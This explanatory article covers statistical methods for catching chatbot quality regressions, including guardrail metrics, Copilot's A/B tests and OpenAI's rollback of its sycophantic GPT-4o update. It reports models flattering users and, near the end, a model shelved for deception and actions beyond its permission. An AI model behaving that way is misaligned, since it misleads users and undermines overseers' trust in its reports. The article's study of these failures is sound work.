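The first row shows how often each chart gives a false alarm. A developer who wants to catch drops faster has to accept more false alarms. Setting the basic chart's limits at two standard deviations would cut the time to catch a one-standard-deviation shift from 44 days to about 6, but false alarms would come about every 22 days instead of every 370. Running more charts also produces more false alarms. A company with 100 independent CUSUM charts, for different topics and countries, would get one about every five days, and its staff might start to ignore the alarms.

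These times also assume that the normal average stays the same and that one day's deviation doesn't depend on the previous day's. A gradual influx of new users would raise a running total just as a fault would. The developer can compare each Monday with previous Mondays and update the baseline from time to time, but a baseline that adapts quickly will also adjust to a real regression and hide it. Anthropic had similar trouble telling early complaints about Claude from normal variation.

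Even a large drop in quality can go unnoticed if the metric doesn't track quality. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether automated measures of a model's replies could warn of falling accuracy in long conversations. None could do so reliably and in time without false alarms. As the model got more answers wrong, its replies became more alike and stayed coherent, so the measures moved in the wrong direction. The study measured text, not user reactions, but flattery could similarly push ratings in the wrong direction.

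### Reducing the noise

Developers can reduce noise by using what they know about each user from before the update. Someone who gave many thumbs-down last month will probably do so again, whether or not the chatbot changed. But subtracting each user's old rate from their new one can increase noise, because a rate based on a few answers is itself noisy. If users get 10 answers in each period and the within-user correlation is 0.05, their old and new rates have a correlation of only 0.34, and subtracting one from the other increases the variance by about 31%.

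Covariate adjustment subtracts only part of the difference. A covariate is something the developer knew about a user before the test, such as their past rating rate, country or usual topics. For the past rating rate, the formula is:

adjusted rate = new rate − θ × (old rate − average old rate)

With the best choice of θ (theta), the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the old and new rates. In the example it falls by about 12%, which would lower the p-value for Meta's 9.7% rise from 0.08 to about 0.06. The variance would fall by about 70% for users as heavy as the engineers in Google's logs, who sent about 97 messages each, if the within-user correlation were the same.

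A method that relies on users' past ratings does nothing for new users, who have none. Following the same people over time also helps when comparing ratings before and after an update, because newcomers can't move the average. Regular users' tasks still change, though, which can move it.

The other option is to use a signal that occurs more often. In the UXBench logs, rephrasings were about 70 times as common as dislikes. In a test with 40,000 such sessions per arm, the developer could reliably detect a change of about 5% in rephrasings, but dislikes would have to change by roughly half.

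Rephrasing is more common than a thumbs-down, but it is a noisier signal because people often rephrase for reasons unrelated to quality. Suppose an update spoils an extra 1% of answers, and a spoiled answer makes a thumbs-down 2 percentage points more likely and a rephrasing 30 points more likely. If the normal rates are 0.1% for thumbs-down and 10% for rephrasing, they rise to 0.12% and 10.3%. Detecting the rise in thumbs-down takes about 400,000 answers per arm, and detecting the rise in rephrasing takes about 160,000. Although rephrasing is 100 times as common, it reduces the number of answers needed by only 60%.

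Software can also score the tone of users' follow-up messages, which covers far more answers than thumbs ratings do. But when Nam and colleagues did this, only about 0.2% of messages were extremely negative, so a developer who counted only those would have even fewer events than one who counted thumbs ratings.

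## How do online experiments use guardrail metrics to catch regressions?

Bing's revenue rose sharply in two experiments, one with the bug that gave users poor results and one with a change to its ads. The ad change raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. In their textbook on online experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that it didn't significantly hurt key measures of user experience, and that Bing got the same result when it repeated the test over a long period.

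Revenue rose in both cases, so Bing needed guardrail metrics to tell the improvement from the fault. *A Dirty Dozen*, by Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, draws on thousands of experiments at Microsoft to describe how teams misread their metrics. A blog post about the paper, also titled *A dirty dozen* (acolyer, 2017), gives page load time on Bing and MSN as an example of a guardrail metric. A chatbot's guardrails might include response time, regenerations and written complaints.

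### Setting up the test

Before the test starts, the developer should write down the target metric, the guardrails, how much harm it would accept on each, and how long the test will run. With a dozen metrics, one will often improve by chance, and a team that chooses its target afterwards can pick that one.

The developer then assigns users at random and keeps each user on one version. If a chatbot switched versions between messages, the developer couldn't tell which one had brought a user back the next day. Tests often include only a small share of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes Meta's tests of the models behind its social chat characters, which typically gave each version 10% of traffic.

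The next check is whether each arm contains the expected number of users. Suppose a developer assigns 50,000 people to each version, but the new version sometimes hangs before its first answer. If 1,000 people give up at that point and never appear in the log, the results will contain 50,000 users of the old version and 49,000 of the new one. With 99,000 users and an even split, each arm should have about 49,500, with a standard deviation of 157. Each arm is 500 users away from that number, and a deviation that large would happen by chance about once in 700 tests. The missing people are those who had the worst experience, so every average for the new version will look better than it should.

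This fault is a sample ratio mismatch, which *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* describes as one of the most useful signs of data-quality problems. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025) cites an earlier analysis that found mismatches in about 10% of LinkedIn's triggered analyses. The paper treats the metric results as invalid until the team has found and fixed the cause.

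A single metric can have the same problem even when the numbers of users match. In an MSN test that acolyer recounts, homepage links opened in a new browser tab for one group only. Users in that group still had the homepage open after reading an article, while users in the other group might have to load it again, so the average load time would cover different sets of page loads. Similarly, if a chatbot update prompts more short follow-up questions, the average response time may fall even though no answer arrives faster.

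### How long to run it and when to stop

Meta's tests of its chat characters ran for seven days. People ask for different things on weekdays and weekends, and a full week covers both. Extending the test also reduces noise, but less than adding users does. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) splits the variance into two parts, one of which persists over time when the same people stay in the test. If people get 10 answers a week and the within-user correlation is 0.05, a second week narrows the confidence interval by about 18%. Doubling the number of users for one week would narrow it by 29%.

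Checking the results daily and stopping at the first significant difference produces false findings. If two versions are equally good and the developer tests at the 5% level on each of seven days, it will find a significant difference on at least one day about 17% of the time. The simplest fix is to judge success only at the planned end of the experiment. Stopping early for harm is easier to defend, because a false alarm delays the update, while a false success gives everyone a worse product. Requiring a significance level of 0.7% at each of the seven checks would keep the overall rate of false alarms below 5%.

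Companies also limit the damage by releasing a version in stages. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), about AI systems for businesses, recommends first giving the new version a small share of live traffic, such as 10%, and returning to the old one automatically if the metrics get worse. This protects most users but makes small regressions harder to detect. If an even split of all traffic can detect a change as small as 1%, the smallest detectable change rises to 1.7% when the new version gets 10% of traffic, and to 5% when it gets 1%. Kohavi, Tang and Xu call the stage with the most statistical power the maximum power ramp. A developer could spend a few hours at 1% looking for crashes, then a week or more at an even split measuring quality, before moving everyone over.

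### Why "no significant change" doesn't rule out harm

When a guardrail metric shows no significant drop, it may have stayed level, or the test may have been too small to detect a drop. A non-inferiority test separates these cases. The developer sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept, and the new version passes only if the confidence interval excludes losses greater than that margin. The invented results below are for return visits, with a margin of 2%.

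| Test | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval | Significant drop? | Within the 2% margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5% | −1.2% to +0.2% | No | Yes |
| B | −0.5% | −4.5% to +3.5% | No | No |
| C | −1.2% | −1.7% to −0.7% | Yes | Yes |
| D | −4.0% | −5.5% to −2.5% | Yes | No |

A developer who only looks for significant drops would pass both A and B, although B is compatible with a loss of 4.5%. In C, return visits almost certainly fell, but by less than the 2% the developer said it would accept. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends running both kinds of test on each guardrail, partly to protect against margins that are larger than necessary. A result like C should make a developer reconsider whether 2% was a sensible margin.

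Non-inferiority tests are harder to pass when there are several guardrails. A harmless update with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising that to 80% requires about 96% power on each guardrail. Developers may be tempted to widen the non-inferiority margins instead.

Small permitted losses can also add up. If each of five updates loses 2% against the version before it, the fifth is almost 10% worse than the original, even though every update passed. Comparing each new version only with the current one would not reveal this, so a developer needs to test against an older version occasionally or keep a small group of users on it.

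### GitHub Copilot's guardrails

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, by Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams (2026), describes such experiments in detail. Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. It used to rely on one model to complete code at the cursor, another to change nearby lines, and a third to suggest edits further away. The teams merged the two editing models in the first phase and added completion in the second. They mainly wanted a faster, simpler system that was no worse than the old one, so their guardrails mattered more than usual.

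They randomly chose a small fraction of eligible users for each experiment and split them equally between versions. Most experiments lasted at least 7 days, some lasted 14 and the shortest lasted 5. None of the reported experiments had a sample ratio mismatch. The table shows their twelve metrics and the role of each in the first phase.

| Metric | What it measures | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Shown suggestions | Suggestions displayed per user | Other |
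| Accepted suggestions | Suggestions accepted per user | Guardrail |
| Dismissed suggestions | Suggestions explicitly dismissed per user | Guardrail |
| Ignored suggestions | Suggestions neither accepted nor dismissed, per user | Guardrail |
| Retained characters, 30 seconds | Characters accepted and not reverted after 30 seconds, per user | Guardrail |
| Retained characters, 5 minutes | The same after 5 minutes | Guardrail |
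| Recurring engagement | Share of users who accept a suggestion on at least two days | Guardrail |
| Time to display | Delay before the suggestion appears | Target |
| Time to produce | Delay before the model responds | Target |
| Output tokens | Length of the model's response, in pieces of words | Target |
| Prompt tokens | Length of the text sent to the model | Other |
| Cached suggestion share | Share of shown suggestions that the editor had already stored | Other |

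A candidate had to achieve its intended improvement without a statistically significant regression in any guardrail, a condition the teams call "necessary but not sufficient". They also looked at the direction and width of each confidence interval, tested candidates by hand, and delayed a launch if the results were too uncertain to rule out a regression. They give no numerical margins, so how much uncertainty was too much was a matter of judgment.

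The model from the first phase cut the time to display by 6.8%, with no significant regression in any guardrail. But dismissals changed by +16.0% ± 19.1 points, so the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 3% fall to a 35% rise. This result would have failed a non-inferiority test unless the teams had been willing to accept a third more dismissals. The model became the baseline for the second phase, and the teams never tested the final system against the original three models.

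### More suggestions accepted, less code kept

In the second phase, the teams tested the merged model against the two models it was replacing. They first changed only the model, then ran another experiment that also changed the client, the part of the code editor that requests and displays suggestions. The figures after ± are half the width of the 95% confidence interval, in percentage points.

| Metric | New model only | New model and client changes |
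|---|---|---|
| Time to display | −10.8% ± 1.6 | −11.0% ± 1.1 |
| Shown suggestions | +7.7% ± 6.9 | +4.8% ± 6.2 |
| Accepted suggestions | +2.9% ± 7.5 | +4.4% ± 7.4 |
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.2% ± 12.2 | −10.1% ± 9.9 |
| Ignored suggestions | +9.3% ± 6.9 | +5.6% ± 6.1 |
| Retained characters, 30 seconds | −13.3% ± 7.5 | −3.3% ± 5.7 |
| Retained characters, 5 minutes | −11.6% ± 7.8 | −2.4% ± 6.0 |
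| Recurring engagement | +2.0% ± 4.0 | +2.9% ± 2.5 |

With only the model changed, suggestions arrived faster and users accepted about as many as before. A team that tracked only speed and acceptances would probably have launched the new model. But the amount of code users still kept after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%, and dismissals rose by 12.2%.

Together, the two changes imply about 16% fewer retained characters per accepted suggestion (0.867 ÷ 1.029). People may have deleted more of what they accepted, or the suggestions may have been shorter. The metric can't separate these explanations because it counts characters, not the share of accepted text that survives. The loss was no larger after 5 minutes than after 30 seconds, so there is no sign that people gradually discovered the code was bad.

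Dismissals rose partly because users saw 7.7% more suggestions. Dismissals per suggestion shown rose by only about 4%. Users whose typing is interrupted more often may still be worse off, so it makes sense to count dismissals per user as well.

The client changes then turned the rise in dismissals into a fall, with the same model. The teams made four:

- They gave the system a better guess at how each response would begin, which sped it up.
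- They displayed long suggestions progressively as the text arrived.
- They chose the visual format of a suggestion by comparing the code before and after the edit.
- They stopped a suggestion that the user had ignored from reappearing in another format.

In a separate comparison with the model held fixed, the last change alone cut dismissals by 22.4% and made suggestions appear about 4% more slowly. Switching off progressive display reduced accepted suggestions by 10.2%. If regenerations or complaints rise after a chatbot update, developers should therefore check whether the interface changed before attributing the rise to the model.

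The fall in retained characters was no longer statistically significant with the client changes, and Microsoft deployed this version. The confidence interval for the change after 30 seconds still runs from −9.0% to +2.4%. A test of this size could reliably show that a harmless update stays within a margin of about 8%. A 2% margin would take about 16 times as many users.

### How many comparisons the teams made

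The teams caution that they didn't correct their p-values for the 12 metrics or the 24 candidates they tested across both phases. That makes 288 comparisons, of which about 14 would be significant at the 5% level even if no candidate had changed anything.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 12 metrics a p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.0042. The shorter delays easily meet this threshold, but the 10% fall in dismissals (p = 0.045) and the rise in recurring engagement (p = 0.022) do not. In the test of the model alone, the loss of retained characters meets it at both 30 seconds (p = 0.0005) and 5 minutes (p = 0.0038), but the rise in dismissals (p = 0.049) does not. The loss of retained characters is therefore the best-supported regression in that test, and the evidence on dismissals is weak in both experiments.

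Correcting guardrails this strictly makes real regressions easier to miss. A lenient threshold on a guardrail mostly leads to unnecessary investigations, while on a target metric it lets a developer claim improvements that didn't happen. The Copilot teams used uncorrected p-values for both, which was cautious for the guardrails but made false improvements more likely.

They also took the published results for each launched model from the same experiments they had used to select it. A candidate that was partly lucky in those experiments is more likely to be chosen, so the results may overstate the improvement.

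### What the Copilot experiments missed

In the second round of experiments, two candidates met all the numerical criteria. Staff who used them then noticed that they made suggestions too often, repeated existing code and inserted new code in the wrong place. For example, if a programmer was adding a password field after the email field throughout a file, the model might write the right code but put it before the email field, or a line too late. Neither the benchmarks nor the experiments had revealed this.

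The Copilot teams don't explain why the metrics missed the misplaced code. It may have affected too few suggestions to move an average, or programmers may have accepted the code and moved it themselves. The teams turned the failures staff had found into a set of 19 test cases, trained the model on corrected examples, and added an automatic grader that penalized the fault. Later candidates had to do well on the 19 cases before the teams tested them further.

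They also checked whether their benchmarks predicted the results of the experiments, using the 20 candidates whose tests ran to completion. They had stopped the other four tests early, mostly because interim results showed clear regressions. None of the correlations remained significant after they corrected for the number they had tested. Some were in the wrong direction. For example, candidates that scored higher on a benchmark of common editing situations tended to draw more dismissals. The most consistent result came from a benchmark in which an AI judge estimates whether users would accept or reject a suggestion. Candidates with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections tended to draw fewer dismissals in both phases.

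With at most ten experiments per phase, only a very strong correlation could have been statistically significant. For that last benchmark, the 95% interval for the first-phase correlation ran from −0.95 to −0.09. The candidates had also passed offline screening, so their scores probably varied less than those of all the models the teams trained. The result gives little reason to trust these benchmarks as substitutes for experiments, but it doesn't prove they are useless.

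A survey added a little evidence. During an internal experiment in the summer of 2026, the teams asked about 200 of the most active users, all on the new version, how a week of suggestions compared with earlier weeks. Of the 25 who replied, 3 noticed an improvement, 22 noticed no difference and none noticed a decline. The teams give 11.3% as the upper limit on the share of such users who noticed a decline, because at that rate the chance of finding none among 25 would be 0.887²⁵, or about 5%. This assumes that respondents resemble those who didn't reply. The respondents also knew they were in an experiment and had to compare from memory, and nobody surveyed the group on the old version. Still, the written comments included details that the metrics couldn't capture, such as suggestions that intercepted the Tab or Enter key or restored text the user had just deleted.

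### When offline scores do predict experiments

Other companies report that offline tests predict live results better. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) plots offline scores for versions V0 to V10 of a support chatbot against customer satisfaction in live use, and the two rose together. Customer support is a narrower task than general chat, so a test set can cover more of it. But two measures that both improve across releases will correlate even if something else, such as better help pages, raised satisfaction.

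In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours. They ran each candidate model on 4,832 fixed examples, scored its answers with the classifier, and converted the difference from the current model into a predicted change in engagement. They then compared these predictions with the results of seven-day experiments. After finalizing the method, they tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It had an F1 score of 81.1%, which combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes it predicted. It never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction. The classifier's raw score had an F1 of 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times.

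The predictions agreed with the experiments better when the two models were in different capability tiers than when they were in the same tier, as successive updates often are. The researchers chose their analysis after the results were known, and they recommend the tool only for deciding which candidates to test first. Because the tool was built to predict engagement, an update that made answers worse but more enjoyable could score well both offline and in the experiment that checks it.

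### Novelty, memory and short tests

People often react to a change because it is new. They may send more messages to a chatbot with a livelier tone until the tone becomes familiar, or dislike a reorganized answer until they get used to it. In an invented example, an update permanently lowers messages per user by 1%, but novelty adds 6% on the first day, and that increase halves every two days.

| Period measured | Average change in messages |
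|---|---|
| Days 1 to 7 | +1.7% |
| Days 1 to 14 | +0.5% |
| Days 1 to 28 | −0.3% |
| Days 8 to 14 only | −0.8% |

A seven-day test would show an improvement. Leaving out the first week gives a much better estimate of the lasting effect, so developers should plot results by the number of days since each user first saw the new version. That plot can also mislead if users who disliked the update have already left.

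Chatbots also carry conversations and saved memories from one version to the next. According to *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, 2025), the same model can answer the same question very differently in a test without history and in a user's own chat session. When an A/B test begins, both groups have conversations and memories from the old version. A new version that continues an old conversation may imitate its tone, which would make the update's effect look smaller than it will be a few months later. After the test, people who return to the old version keep their chats with the new one. The Copilot teams drew a new random sample for every experiment, which should spread these leftover chats and memories evenly between the groups. Users can also affect each other, for example when colleagues on different versions share answers. Kohavi, Tang and Xu devote a chapter to this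 kind of leakage.

Tests are also too short to catch mistakes that people discover only months later, and frequent releases leave even less time. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its Composer model on user behavior and can produce a new version in about five hours, so it can't wait a week to judge each one. Cursor reports that in A/B tests of improvements to Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These measures are useful for catching faults that programmers notice quickly.

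### Guardrails with the same bias as the target

A guardrail metric only helps if the fault moves it in a different direction from the target metric. Meta's tests of its chat characters used two success measures. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engaged, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after launch improved on these measures, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

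Breadth (the number of users) and depth (messages per user) can sometimes check each other. Suppose 50 heavy users send 40 messages each and 50 light users send 4 each, an average of 22. If an update drives away half the light users, the average among those who remain rises to 28. Depth has risen 27% although nobody is sending more messages, and the drop from 100 users to 75 reveals the problem.

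These two guardrails wouldn't protect against flattery, which could raise both. Adding thumbs-up ratings, return visits and message counts wouldn't help either, because a flattering update could improve all of them. For example, OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update looked favorable. Meta did monitor other properties of its models, including instruction violations, needless refusals and how often answers had a positive tone. The measure of positive tone rose by 33% between the first version and the fifteenth, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement. To use such a measure as a guardrail against flattery, a developer would have to treat a large rise as a warning and also check how often the chatbot agrees with users who are wrong.

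## Why did thumbs data and A/B tests approve OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025?

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version. The rollout finished on Friday, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update.

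The new version flattered people so heavily that some users began testing how far it would go. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it had potential. Another asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realized, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company considered this a safety concern.

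### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished the rollout and began two days of monitoring |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended and, late that night, changed the system prompt |
| Monday, April 28 | Began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
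| Tuesday, April 29 | Published a short explanation |
| Friday, May 2 | Published a longer one |

OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly while it prepared the rollback. The rollback took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

During the two days of monitoring, OpenAI looked at early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. It hasn't said which of these convinced it that something was wrong, and it doesn't mention a fall in thumbs ratings in either of its posts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, attribute the complaints to the company's "most vocal users". The people who complained on social media may have been a minority, and the average rating may have stayed as good as in the A/B test.

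### What OpenAI thinks went wrong in training

OpenAI's short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback without fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment that pleases someone at first may annoy them days later, but a thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher training data. OpenAI usually tests such changes separately before combining them into one model, and each of these had looked beneficial by itself. The change to user feedback added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

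Adding a signal can weaken an existing one even if the old one's weight stays the same. In the earlier invented example, answer A scored 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user liking, while answer B scored 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, training favored A. Suppose the developer adds a thumbs signal that has a weight of 0.25 and scores both answers the same way the liking signal does. Correctness then falls from 80% to 64% of the total weight. If memory also lets the model tailor its flattery to the user, raising B's liking and thumbs scores to 1.0, B's weighted total is 0.93 against 0.90 for A, so training favors B.

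| Change | Total reward for A | Total reward for B | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.66 | A |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.90 | 0.885 | A |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.68 | A |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.93 | B |

Each change passes when the developer tests it alone, but combining the two reverses the result. This is one way that changes that looked good individually could have made the update sycophantic, though OpenAI hasn't published its real weights or explained how memory and fresher data would affect the primary signal.

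OpenAI called its account of the cause an "early assessment" and said that each change in the update "may have played a part". It thought user feedback had likely amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because feedback can favor more agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account. They write that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that its training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked, but they don't explain how the teams established this. OpenAI could have settled the question by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but it doesn't report such an experiment in either of its posts.

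### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on more than thumbs ratings. The Wall Street Journal article in To Vima reports that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their choices. OpenAI's internal name for the method was LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", according to passages from another Journal article that ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Prerelease versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on the method, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. The Journal cites unnamed people involved in the training, and OpenAI's two posts don't mention training on side-by-side choices.

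If these reports are right, the April thumbs signal added to an existing preference for pleasing answers. That would help explain why the version OpenAI restored, a late March update known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

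GG was probably also the old version in the A/B test, since it was the default at the time. If so, the test could show whether people preferred the April update to a version that already flattered them, but not that both flattered too much. Testing against a version from 2024 might have shown how much more flattering the model had become, if OpenAI was also measuring flattery.

### Why each check passed

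OpenAI's offline evaluations, including its tests of behavior, generally looked good, but the company later concluded that they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

The safety evaluations could have blocked the launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about topics like suicide and health. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. None of these tests would have stopped a release because the model praised a bad business plan.

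OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although the company knew about the problem. Its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch checks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was still developing sycophancy tests, and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A developer can run such a test without users, for example by asking each factual question twice, once neutrally and once as someone who states a wrong belief, and counting how often the answer changes to match that belief.

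The A/B test was the strongest evidence in favor of the update. OpenAI reported only that the small group of users in the test seemed to like the model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that engineers had made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of that handful, users preferred the answers of one version, known as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

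Bing's researchers had favored return visits because bad search results drive people away. HH raised the daily return rate while making the answers worse, so return visits failed as a guardrail, as one would expect with flattery. A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because the result was probably accurate about what people preferred, and more users would only have made OpenAI surer of it.

The last check, hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts, came closest to catching the problem. Some testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had thought HH praised users extravagantly and tried too hard to prolong conversations.

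The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both could be true if people raised the issue in the channel but didn't record it as a test result. The testers may also have meant by "tone" what the public later called flattery.

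### The decision to launch

OpenAI had to choose between the A/B test results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because the signals from users were positive. It later said this was the wrong call.

The decision to release the update was more defensible at the time than it looks now. The testers were a small group of specialists whose tastes ordinary users might not share. They had no measurements to back up their impression, and some were worried about something other than sycophancy. A company that held back every update that felt slightly off to someone would release very few.

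But OpenAI had options between launching and canceling. Microsoft's Copilot teams turned the misplaced code their staff noticed into test cases for later candidates. OpenAI could have collected 50 conversations in which its testers saw HH praise people too much, then checked how GG handled the same requests. Flattery is harder to grade than misplaced code, but the results would have given the company something more specific than testers' feelings to compare with the A/B test.

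### User feedback as a reward and as evidence

OpenAI used thumbs ratings to help train the model, then used thumbs ratings from the A/B test, along with side-by-side choices and usage, to help decide whether it was good enough to release. If users rate agreeable answers higher, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the higher ratings it then gets in the A/B test count as an improvement. The test wasn't independent of the training, which is a general problem with using the same kind of signal as both a reward and a check.

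A/B tests can also lead to more flattering models without any training. Suppose a company has five candidates that are equally accurate but differ in how much they flatter. If users like flattery and the company always launches the candidate they like best, it will tend to launch the most flattering one. The company then starts its next update from that model. HH won this kind of test, so OpenAI could have removed thumbs ratings from training and still chosen a version that flattered too much.

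Training and launch decisions therefore need different fixes. A developer can change what the model learns by giving thumbs ratings less weight in training. To make better launch decisions, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on whether users were pleased.

### What OpenAI hasn't disclosed

Outsiders can't check most of this explanation, because OpenAI's posts leave out:

- the weight of the thumbs signal and of the primary reward signal
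- how OpenAI turned thumbs into a score, including how it treated unrated answers
- what share of answers users rated, and whether that share differed between versions
- how many people were in the A/B test, how long it ran and which version they were compared with
- how much the ratings, preferences and return visits improved, and how uncertain those estimates were
- how sycophantic the model was before and after the update

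The posts don't give enough information to tell whether the rise in daily returns in the A/B test was large or barely significant. A large rise might have been a reason for suspicion, since sessions per user hardly moved in most of Bing's experiments. If the rise was barely significant, OpenAI overruled its testers on weak evidence.

### What OpenAI promised

In the two posts, OpenAI said that it would:

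- formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is qualitative
- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process
- give hands-on testing more weight, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- sometimes let interested users try a model and comment on it before launch
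- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback
- let users choose from several default personalities

By November 2025, customers could choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". OpenAI now also announces smaller changes. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that the release notes for the October 2026 Luna update listed reducing overly flattering language as an aim. OpenAI also published that update's accuracy losses.

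Some evidence suggests that the models have become less sycophantic. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, relays OpenAI's claim that GPT-5, released in August 2025, cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. These two studies are more independent than OpenAI's figure, but they don't show whether a poor sycophancy score would now stop a launch.

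In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, because of how it behaved in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the model was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it told users what it had done.

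The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise to treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, but it differs from the April 2025 choice. Internal tests had found the faults, which were deception and unauthorized action, and neither report mentions an A/B test in which users had liked the model. The company was also under pressure after several incidents in which its models had got around restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes a blocking alignment evaluation, but it takes place before staff use a model internally and is part of securing a system with dangerous cyber abilities. It is still unknown how OpenAI would now decide about a pleasant, popular model that its testers disliked.

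It's also hard to tell whether OpenAI gives more weight to long-term satisfaction, partly because users have pushed it in both directions. Their complaints helped end the April 2025 update, but when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, many people found the new model cold and complained so strongly that OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o, a sycophantic model, for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chatted with the model each day.

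In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that these signals include one-click feedback, and that relying on them had significantly increased daily active users, according to OpenAI's internal dashboards. Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of using these signals and could now get the benefits.

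## Why does feedback used as a training reward stop working as an independent check?

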